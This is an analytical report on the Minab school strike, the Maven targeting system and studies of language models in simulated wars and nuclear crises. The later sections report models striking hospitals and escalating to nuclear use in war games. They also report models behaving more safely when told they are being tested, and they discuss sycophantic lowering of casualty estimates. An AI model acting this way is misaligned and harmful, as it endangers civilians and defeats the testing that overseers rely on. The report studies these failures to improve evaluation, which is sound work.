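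Reported death tolls differ. Amnesty International puts the total at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian state media give a total of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March they had reported at least 175 deaths. Military Times also gives the figure 168, but as the minimum for everyone killed. Bloomberg's reconstruction, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), says more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

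### What Maven does

The US military planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the data company Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. It shows more than 150 streams of data on one screen, including radar and intercepted signals. Planners use it to choose targets, match each with a weapon and send the plan for approval. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes them clicking and dragging through work that used to take hours or days.

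The name Maven also covers older image-recognition programs whose accuracy drops sharply in bad weather. Those programs matter most for targets that move or that nobody has identified yet. The Minab site was almost certainly a "deliberate target", a fixed place that analysts had picked in advance, so Maven could start from an existing record. Image recognition therefore probably had little to do with the strike.

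The American version of Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of its role vary. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), lists intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Military Times adds that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post attributes suggesting, locating and ranking targets to Maven as a whole, which is the safer reading. No public account says whether Claude processed the Minab file or what it did with the file.

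Admiral Brad Cooper heads U.S. Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. He said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Nothing published since contradicts that.

### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the naval base formed a single compound. The Washington Post analysed satellite pictures and found that a wall separated them from 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), notes that the school still lay within the same outer walls as the base, and that some pupils were the children of IRGC officers. The school was easy to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong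 online presence* describes its web pages, and Iranian business listings also included it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main US database of possible targets, MIDB. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For Minab, that agency was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

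In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and left a remark in a different intelligence tool. Bloomberg reported in June that this tool had no link to MIDB and that the remark never reached commanders (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026).

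Bloomberg reports that The New York Times found targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. The age of the imagery does not explain much, though it is often given as the explanation. Seven-year-old pictures would date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the pitch were already there. Either nobody looked closely at the pictures, or people who looked at them saw a naval facility because the site was labelled as one.

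The Pentagon's target-development platform also carried alerts on records that needed rechecking, according to CNN's sources, who said commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts updated records of mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites until later. This order was sensible because a missile launcher, unlike a naval base, can move in an hour, but it meant that the oldest information was about buildings, which people may have moved into since.

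An additional step in US doctrine, the optional process of target vetting, might have caught the error. In this process, officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether Centcom used this process. Even if it did, the officials would have had to find a remark in a tool that the database did not point to.

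### A thousand targets in a day

General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The Intercept (2026) reports that Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent US or Israeli campaign. The aim was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower start might have led to American and Israeli deaths.

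Staff had only days to assess the list. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past conflicts, and that Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Updating the underlying records is far slower. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old records of targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year.

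The Pentagon had cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources blame the lack of a review on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory. They include mapping the civilians around a target, so a reviewer could well have found the school, which had a website. However, Bloomberg's sources were unsure that a review would have raised doubts.

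### What investigators have disclosed

Cooper ordered an investigation in March and gave it to an Air Force general from outside Centcom. Public knowledge of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously, mainly to Bloomberg and CNN. In the September account in the Los Angeles Times, they describe a series of small failures rather than a single disastrous decision, and list the outdated record, the rush, the missing civilian-protection review and too much reliance on Maven. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

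Centcom received a version of the report in April, but the Pentagon had still not released it by late September. Cohen reports that the military never ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts study all the intelligence on a strike. That stage had not begun by early July. One of Cohen's sources saw this as damage control. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the report needed more time because the failures went back years. The public still does not know who approved the target, whether the optional vetting took place or how many of the other 1,000 records were equally old.

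In September, a UN fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had gone astray and found that the US had aimed at the school building (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). This agrees with the stale-record explanation, in which the missiles flew where planners sent them. The US could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission found reasonable grounds for the war crime of an indiscriminate attack and held that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", so a strike can be a crime even without malice.

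According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026), Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. Even if that is right, being on a base does not make a school a lawful target, and the claim does not explain why the missiles hit that building.

### The argument over AI

Former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed human analysts, who they said had missed public information and changes in satellite pictures. They thought software that can process far more information than a person might have caught the mistake. A former senior defence official also told The Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, because the US had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. These accounts are persuasive about where the error began, since the wrong label was years older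 than Claude and people had the chance to correct it.

It is less persuasive as a defence of how the military used its software. Albergotti reports that computer vision able to compare satellite images was available, but that reviewers commonly used it only after they had noticed something odd, so it was unlikely to catch a change they had missed. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports the claim that software can help, but without figures for missed errors and false flags, it is weak evidence that the function would have helped at Minab.

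Others put more blame on speed and trust. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a warning from Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House that people may rely too much on such systems and fail to double-check them. It also says that AI's part in the Minab strike is unclear. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The best evidence for this view is the investigators' finding that staff expected Maven to flag old data. These staff showed a specific form of automation bias, skipping a check because they thought the machine was doing it.

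Both sides rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to prefer one answer. Blaming Maven takes some pressure off commanders, while blaming analysts protects a programme that the Pentagon was adopting across the armed forces. The present record establishes that the target entered Maven with its old label, that Maven greatly shortened the planning and that people approved the strike. The September account also describes the site emerging as a recommended target for the first day, but does not specify how far Maven's ranking was responsible. The claim that slower planning would have saved the school is an inference, and reviewers had missed the change for years when they were in no hurry.

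### Why a stale record looks certain

The people and programs that handled the Minab file may each have reasoned correctly from its label, which identified the site as an IRGC naval facility. Such a facility is a lawful target in a war with Iran, so a lawyer could approve it. It would also matter to control of the Strait of Hormuz, so a planner could rank it highly. A model asked to summarise the file would have repeated the label in fluent prose. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. Each approval made the target look better supported without adding independent evidence, as happened with the Patriot units that shared a false radar track.

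The database treats a label from 2013 as if it were as good as one from last week. It should count for less. Let h be the chance that a listed military site changes to civilian use in any one year. If nobody has checked the site for t years, the probability that it is still military is

p = (1 − h)^t.

Nobody has published a value for h. If it were one in 1,000, p would be about 99% after ten years. That might be safe for a single target, but a list of 1,000 such targets would include about ten civilian sites, and nothing in their records would set them apart.

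Faster planning makes this worse if rechecking doesn't speed up too. Suppose a staff can recheck 50 records a day, a recheck always finds the error, and one in 100 ten-year-old records is wrong. If they plan 60 strikes a day from such records, ten go unchecked, and they would expect one wrong strike every ten days. If software lets the same staff plan 1,000 strikes a day, 950 go unchecked, and they would expect nine or ten wrong strikes every day. The number of strikes has risen about 17-fold and the number of wrong ones 95-fold, even though the software has added no errors.

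The true figures may be much lower. Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. Investigations by rights groups and journalists contradict this, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. The count also depends on someone investigating, and it might never include an empty building struck by mistake.

### Maven's early years in Somalia and Syria

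Somalia offers a test of supporters' claim that AI makes targeting more careful, because the US military has used Maven there for longer. US special forces began using Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis published with The Intercept in November, found that civilian harm increased with its introduction and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate.

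The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can only compare the years before and after its arrival. American policy in Somalia also changed the year Maven arrived, which seriously weakens that comparison. The Intercept (2020) reports that President Trump designated parts of the country as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Semafor reports that the Pentagon also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.

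The number of strikes then rose fivefold between October and November 2017, according to Airwars, before Maven arrived in December. If each strike had stayed as dangerous to civilians, that increase alone would have meant about five times as many civilian deaths, with or without AI. Deaths per strike would be a fairer measure, but looser rules could raise that too.

A 2018 strike shows how hard it is to separate the causes. A Pentagon inquiry published by The Intercept (2023) found that a US task force had killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult man. The strike took place under the loosened rules, and the inquiry concluded that the team had followed standard procedures. The two deaths count among those after Maven's arrival, whether or not anyone used Maven that day.

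The numbers are also small enough that a few bad strikes can create or hide a trend. Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007, according to Common Dreams. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that the military may have counted more dead civilians as combatants under the relaxed standards, which would make civilian deaths in the later years look lower than they were.

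Shabibi's analysis therefore weakens the claim that Maven has been shown to protect civilians, but it cannot show that Maven caused the rise in deaths. To test that, researchers would need the military's log of which strikes used the software, so they could compare those strikes with similar ones made without it under the same rules. The next best method would be to study a country where the rules changed in 2017 but Maven arrived later.

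Shabibi also describes a case where Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected this claim and has not released the results of a second review.

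If Barakat's account is right, the image recognition correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed. The detection gave the commander a decision to make in a hurry, and a more accurate detector would have done the same.

### Screens for old records

The formula for p gives a way to set an expiry date. A commander who requires a probability of at least c that a site is still military can use a record for

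t = ln(c) / ln(1 − h)

years since someone last checked it. With h at one in 1,000, a requirement of 99% allows about ten years and a requirement of 99.9% allows one. The stricter figure is what follows from treating a wrongful strike as 999 times as bad as leaving a real target alone, which is not extravagant for a building that might hold 200 children. The military could estimate h by rechecking a random sample of old records and counting how many sites had changed.

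At Minab, though, the system had alerts for old records and commanders overrode them. An expired record should therefore block the target until a named officer accepts the risk for that site. At the start of a war, hundreds of records might expire together, so commanders would have to strike fewer places on the first day or pay analysts to keep the list current in peacetime.

Software can do much of the rechecking. It can compare the newest satellite image with the one used for the target's record, and look up the coordinates on public maps and business listings. Bloomberg mentions Google Maps as one possible source, and the Pentagon announced a similar effort in June, using AI agents. The software should flag questionable targets for human review rather than remove them automatically, because an enemy could easily add a fake school to a public map. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 genuine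 targets, analysts would have 50 extra sites to examine, a manageable number even in a hurried week.

Linking the databases would have added the 2019 remark to the target record, but the remark might have become just one more unread note. In his letter, Kaine asks what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern. A good procedure would suspend the target until someone other than the original analyst had resolved the concern and recorded the reasons.

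The optional vetting step should be compulsory for every fixed target. Analysts who are asked to confirm a naval facility are more likely to confirm one, so they should first get only a current image and coordinates, and say what the place is before they see the database's label. That way they can reach a different answer from the database. This would slow analysts down. Some real bases also look like schools or warehouses from above, so when an analyst disagrees with the label, the target should be checked further before anyone deletes it.

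The planted-error test suggested for Lavender's reviewers would work here too. Testers would relabel 100 schools, clinics and factories as military sites in a copy of the database and count how many reached the approved list. They should include subtle cases, such as a school that shares a wall with a real base. Even if reviewers caught all 100, their true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, so one clean result would not justify 1,000 strikes a day. The most useful version would run the test at 50 targets a day and at 1,000, with and without Maven. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would do more than further anonymous briefings to settle the argument about Minab.

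## Language models in simulated targeting and crises

No public account describes what Claude did with the Minab file, so outsiders cannot judge how a language model handles a real target list and must rely mainly on simulations. Researchers describe a war to the model, let it choose actions, and count the choices that a lawyer or commander ought to reject. They can repeat the same simulated war many times without hurting anyone, and an armed force could screen a model this way before using it.

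Most of these simulations give the model an accurate description of the target and test whether it attacks anyway. That is a different fault from the one at Minab, where a wrong label made a school look like a lawful target.

### A war game with hospitals on the menu

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated wars with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. All three are much older than today's leading models. Each model played 30 games, ten each in the South China Sea, the Middle East and Eastern Europe.

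Every game began with an invented country, Oceana, launching a surprise missile and air attack on its neighbour Eastland. Four other countries had to decide how far to get involved. In each game, one model played all six countries, with separate instructions for each. The game lasted 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions a turn, besides sending messages. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, with five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets included a refugee camp, a hospital and a residential area. The other actions included peace talks, patrols and sanctions. The models were instructed to treat their decisions as if real lives depended on them.

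Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces. The law has no separate category for them, and an object either is a military objective or is not. Striking a dual-use target can be lawful, but it requires careful judgement about proportionality and precaution.

Drinkall used four measures. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per game, and the dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets. The other two measures estimate deaths. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a simulated non-combatant casualty value (SNCV), the number of civilians a strike on it might kill. The mean SNCV is

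(sum of the SNCVs of all such strikes) / (number of such strikes).

The maximum SNCV is the value for the deadliest strike in each game, averaged over all games. Strikes on military targets have no SNCV and do not count.

Suppose that in one game a model strikes a bridge (SNCV 5), a power facility (10), a railway station (30) and a hospital (210). In another game it makes the same four strikes and hits six more bridges.

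| | Four strikes | Ten strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes | 1 | 1 |
| Dual-use strikes | 3 | 9 |
| Mean SNCV | 63.75 | 28.5 |
| Deadliest strike | 210 | 210 |
| Total expected deaths | 255 | 285 |

The second game kills more people, but its mean is less than half as high because the bridges' lower values bring down the average. Anyone who screens models by the mean alone would prefer the more destructive model. The total, which is not among Drinkall's four measures, avoids this problem.

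The values are rough. Each is the average death toll of three of the deadliest recorded attacks on that kind of target over the past decade, so they are high estimates. The hospital's 210 comes from attacks that killed 471, 100 and 60 people. Drinkall uses the values to compare models, not to forecast deaths.

### What the models attacked

All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 did so in 66.7% of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. The mean SNCV was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Strikes on dual-use targets were far more common, at about 15 to 17 per game, and did not differ clearly between models. Civilian strikes did not differ clearly between regions.

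The models differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes followed once they had. LLaMA made about 104 civilian strikes across 20 games and Gemini made 27 across five, so both averaged just over five per affected game. GPT-4o averaged about 4.5. This reading is tentative because Gemini attacked civilians in only five games.

The harm also grew as the wars went on. Across all models, the mean SNCV rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The share of turns with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5% to 25.3%. Gemini made no civilian strikes in the first four turns, so a test that ended there would have given it a perfect score. This matters for testing software agents that work on a plan for days. Drinkall counted the models' choices but did not analyse their stated reasons, so the cause of the rise is unknown,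 though retaliation is one possibility.

Tests of legal knowledge would probably miss this behaviour, because a model could answer the questions correctly and still bomb a hospital on turn 12 of a simulation. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), for example, tests models with multiple-choice questions about military law. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precaution.

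*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct, scoring models on compliance with the law of armed conflict in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31.0%. The leading models sometimes misjudged proportionality when several objectives competed. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without any sign of recognising that hospitals are protected. An army that expects the enemy to jam its communications has good reason to want a small model that works without a network, but these results suggest that such a model would make more legal errors than a larger one.

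### Simulated nuclear crises

Drinkall adapted the method from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, they had models play eight countries and scored how far the models escalated. All five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races tended to develop, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices with arguments for deterrence or for striking first.

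Nuclear weapons were much more prominent in a later experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers across 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

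Play crossed the threshold that Payne set for the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 crossed it in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. These figures may overstate actual use, because they count every action above the threshold, including some threats. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and a rule that simulated accidents raised its action to the maximum.

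GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Testers who used only open-ended games would have judged it the most cautious of the three models. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8% to 23% of the time, but every model recommended actual use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

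Part of the gap is arithmetic, because Payne counted games and the benchmark counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

The rest of the gap may come from opponents who retaliate, the pressure to win, or the threats included in Payne's count. A commander who plans to consult a model throughout a crisis needs the figure for the whole crisis rather than for a single answer.

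A single answer is also unreliable because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and could not tell that the next run might contradict it.

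### Why models escalate

One explanation for escalation is the text that models learn from. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) quotes Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that this text contains a lot about threats, deterrence and the logic of nuclear war, and relatively little about de-escalation. Payne suggests that models may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

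*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers indirect support. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a fictional contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check this. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

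League and Dawson offer a rival explanation, which is the objective given to the models. In their war game between two nuclear-armed countries, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. Training text alone cannot explain this change in behavior, because the training text stayed the same. But League and Dawson played only a few games, and they say their results cannot settle the question. Running the same model through hundreds of games, with and without a stated goal, would be a much better test.

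Objectives are especially dangerous when they reward military success and omit its political consequences. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such objectives could lead a system to recommend escalation repeatedly. This resembles specification gaming, which caused the simulated dogfighter's near-collisions. Touchent's prompt stated that the model's leaders expected a win, included a launch option that guaranteed one, and did not mention civilians. Payne's deadlines may have had a similar effect. If a player is about to lose permanently and the game doesn't penalize a nuclear strike, a strike with any chance of success is better than defeat.

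Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. Suppose a mid-ranking officer may approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians, as Israeli officers reportedly could in October 2023. If the accurate estimate is 25 and the model lowers it by a quarter, the strike falls below the limit and no senior officer sees it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways present sycophancy as a plausible risk and give no measurements from military use. Testers could measure it by giving a model the same strike file twice, once with a note that the commander is eager to attack and once with a note that he or she has doubts. Any consistent difference between the two casualty estimates would be sycophancy, since the notes contain no information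 about who is in the building.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's recommendation as much as the facts do. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93%. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, extra sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points but did not clearly change most models' rates. The country receiving the advice had a larger effect, with models recommending nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, but an instruction about which language to reason in gives no comparable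 reason to change a recommendation.

### Conditions unlike a real headquarters

A responsible military would adapt a commercial model, supply it with real intelligence and rules of engagement, and have officers and lawyers review its proposals, rather than let an unmodified model choose actions for six countries from a menu. Drinkall concedes that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options were strikes, and that the results do not predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. Payne points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A fixed menu can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 19% of crisis answers. But their alternatives tended to combine options or attach conditions, and reviewers could match most of them to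 an option already on the list.

The menu does not fully explain Drinkall's results, though, because the game never required a civilian strike and offered 25 other actions every turn. A player choosing all 252 available actions at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes per game, so even LLaMA mostly avoided them. But a staff officer who ordered three attacks on refugee camps or hospitals in a two-week exercise would lose the job, however often they had chosen something else.

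Militaries already use commercial models. Claude is part of Maven, and Drinkall lists a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning. Drinkall thinks harmful tendencies may survive such retraining because they are hard to remove, but did not test this. Human review helps only if reviewers have the time and information to reject a bad proposal, and the officers checking Lavender's targets said they did not.

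Nobody should read these rates as forecasts, but that objection does not justify skipping the tests. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately, with its own instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the model inside it. If adaptation and review make a system safe, the same simulations should be able to show it.

### When a model recognises the test

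Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that a situation is a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured the effect of telling models outright that they were being tested. The 20 models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than those in the other studies. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set five facts to high or low: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times under each of two conditions, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

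The conditions differed only in one sentence, which told the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. Adding that sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. It fell by 5.4 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 26.8 to almost zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. On average, the relative weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase. The answers looked safer, but a tester could not conclude that the models had become more protective of civilians.

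Chupilkin told the models about the test, so the experiment does not measure how often they would detect one unaided. It does show how much could change if they did. Let s be the share of test games in which a model recognises the test, a its rate of unlawful strikes in those games, and b its rate in the others. The tester measures

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests, and behaves badly in 1% of those and 21% of the rest. The measured rate of bad behaviour is 5%, but it could be 21% in real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test. As long as recognising a test improves behaviour, the measured rate is a minimum estimate of the rate in real use, and a low one may reflect only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's record of never recommending nuclear use has this weakness, because Jensen and colleagues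 did not vary whether their questions looked like a test.

A bad result in a simulation could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats a war as fiction may be more willing to attack than it would be with a real target file. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models took part once Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

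Testers can find out which effect they face by running the same scenario as an announced safety test, as a game, and as an ordinary planning task in the software that staff use. Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones. If the results differ, the planning version deserves the most weight, provided the model cannot easily distinguish it from real work.

### Reading a pass or a fail

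If a model orders a strike on a hospital in a simulation, that shows the tested version can do so under those conditions. This is reason enough to keep it out of target planning until its developers have found the cause and testers have retested it. The result does not show how often the model would order such a strike in a war, or whether an officer would approve it.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a model completes 30 games without attacking a civilian target, its true rate of such attacks could still be as high as about one game in ten. Testers would need about 300 games without an attack to lower that limit to one in a hundred. Even then, the result would apply only to the tested version, instructions, language and length of play. Chupilkin notes that companies can change their models without notice, so a military buyer should insist on a fixed version and repeat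 the test after every update.

Comparisons between models are more useful, because every model faces the same artificial conditions. Drinkall's results give a buyer some reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 to LLaMA 3.1, but they do not clearly separate GPT-4o from either in the number of civilian strikes. They also cannot show whether any of the models is worse than a human planner, since no officers played the game. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either.

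CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes filling that gap with military benchmarks that measure "uplift", the difference in people's performance on the same task with and without AI. The benchmarks would measure time saved, errors avoided and reliability under uncertainty, among other things, and the units of measurement would differ for targeting, logistics and intelligence. CSIS also wants tests of whether a system's proposals comply with the law of armed conflict, whether it adjusts its confidence when new information arrives, whether it detects deception, and whether it leans towards aggression. It wants these tests run in realistic conditions, with active opponents and degraded information, and under shared rules so that buyers can compare the results. CSIS proposes a shared collection of these benchmarks because only about 2% of the benchmark studies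 it found concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats.

Tests of a decision-support system should measure uplift, because the practical choice is between staff with the software and staff without it. But an average improvement can hide a new and rare kind of error, so testers should report the worst cases too. They should also count wrong strikes per day, since faster planning can increase that number even when the software makes each strike more accurate.

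## Directive 3000.09 and US approval rules

A bad test result protects people only if someone has the authority to keep the system out of service. In the United States, that authority over autonomous weapons comes mainly from Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

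### What the directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" was not in the earlier version, and the 2023 revision did not add it. The confusion persists inside the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But a commander could satisfy the text by setting an area, a time limit and a type of target, then letting the weapon choose what to attack.

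The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines broadly to include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and unexpected situations on the battlefield. "Minimise" means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. The directive gives no number for "acceptable", so officials must decide for each weapon how much worse a wrongful strike is than failing to strike an enemy.

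Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. After the first operational test, they must test any further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for new tests.

Some weapons also need senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The head of research must also approve it at the first review, and the head of acquisition at the second. The first review covers the design and test plans, including whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to everything that is not a target. The second covers the test results, training,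 displays and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. If the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again.

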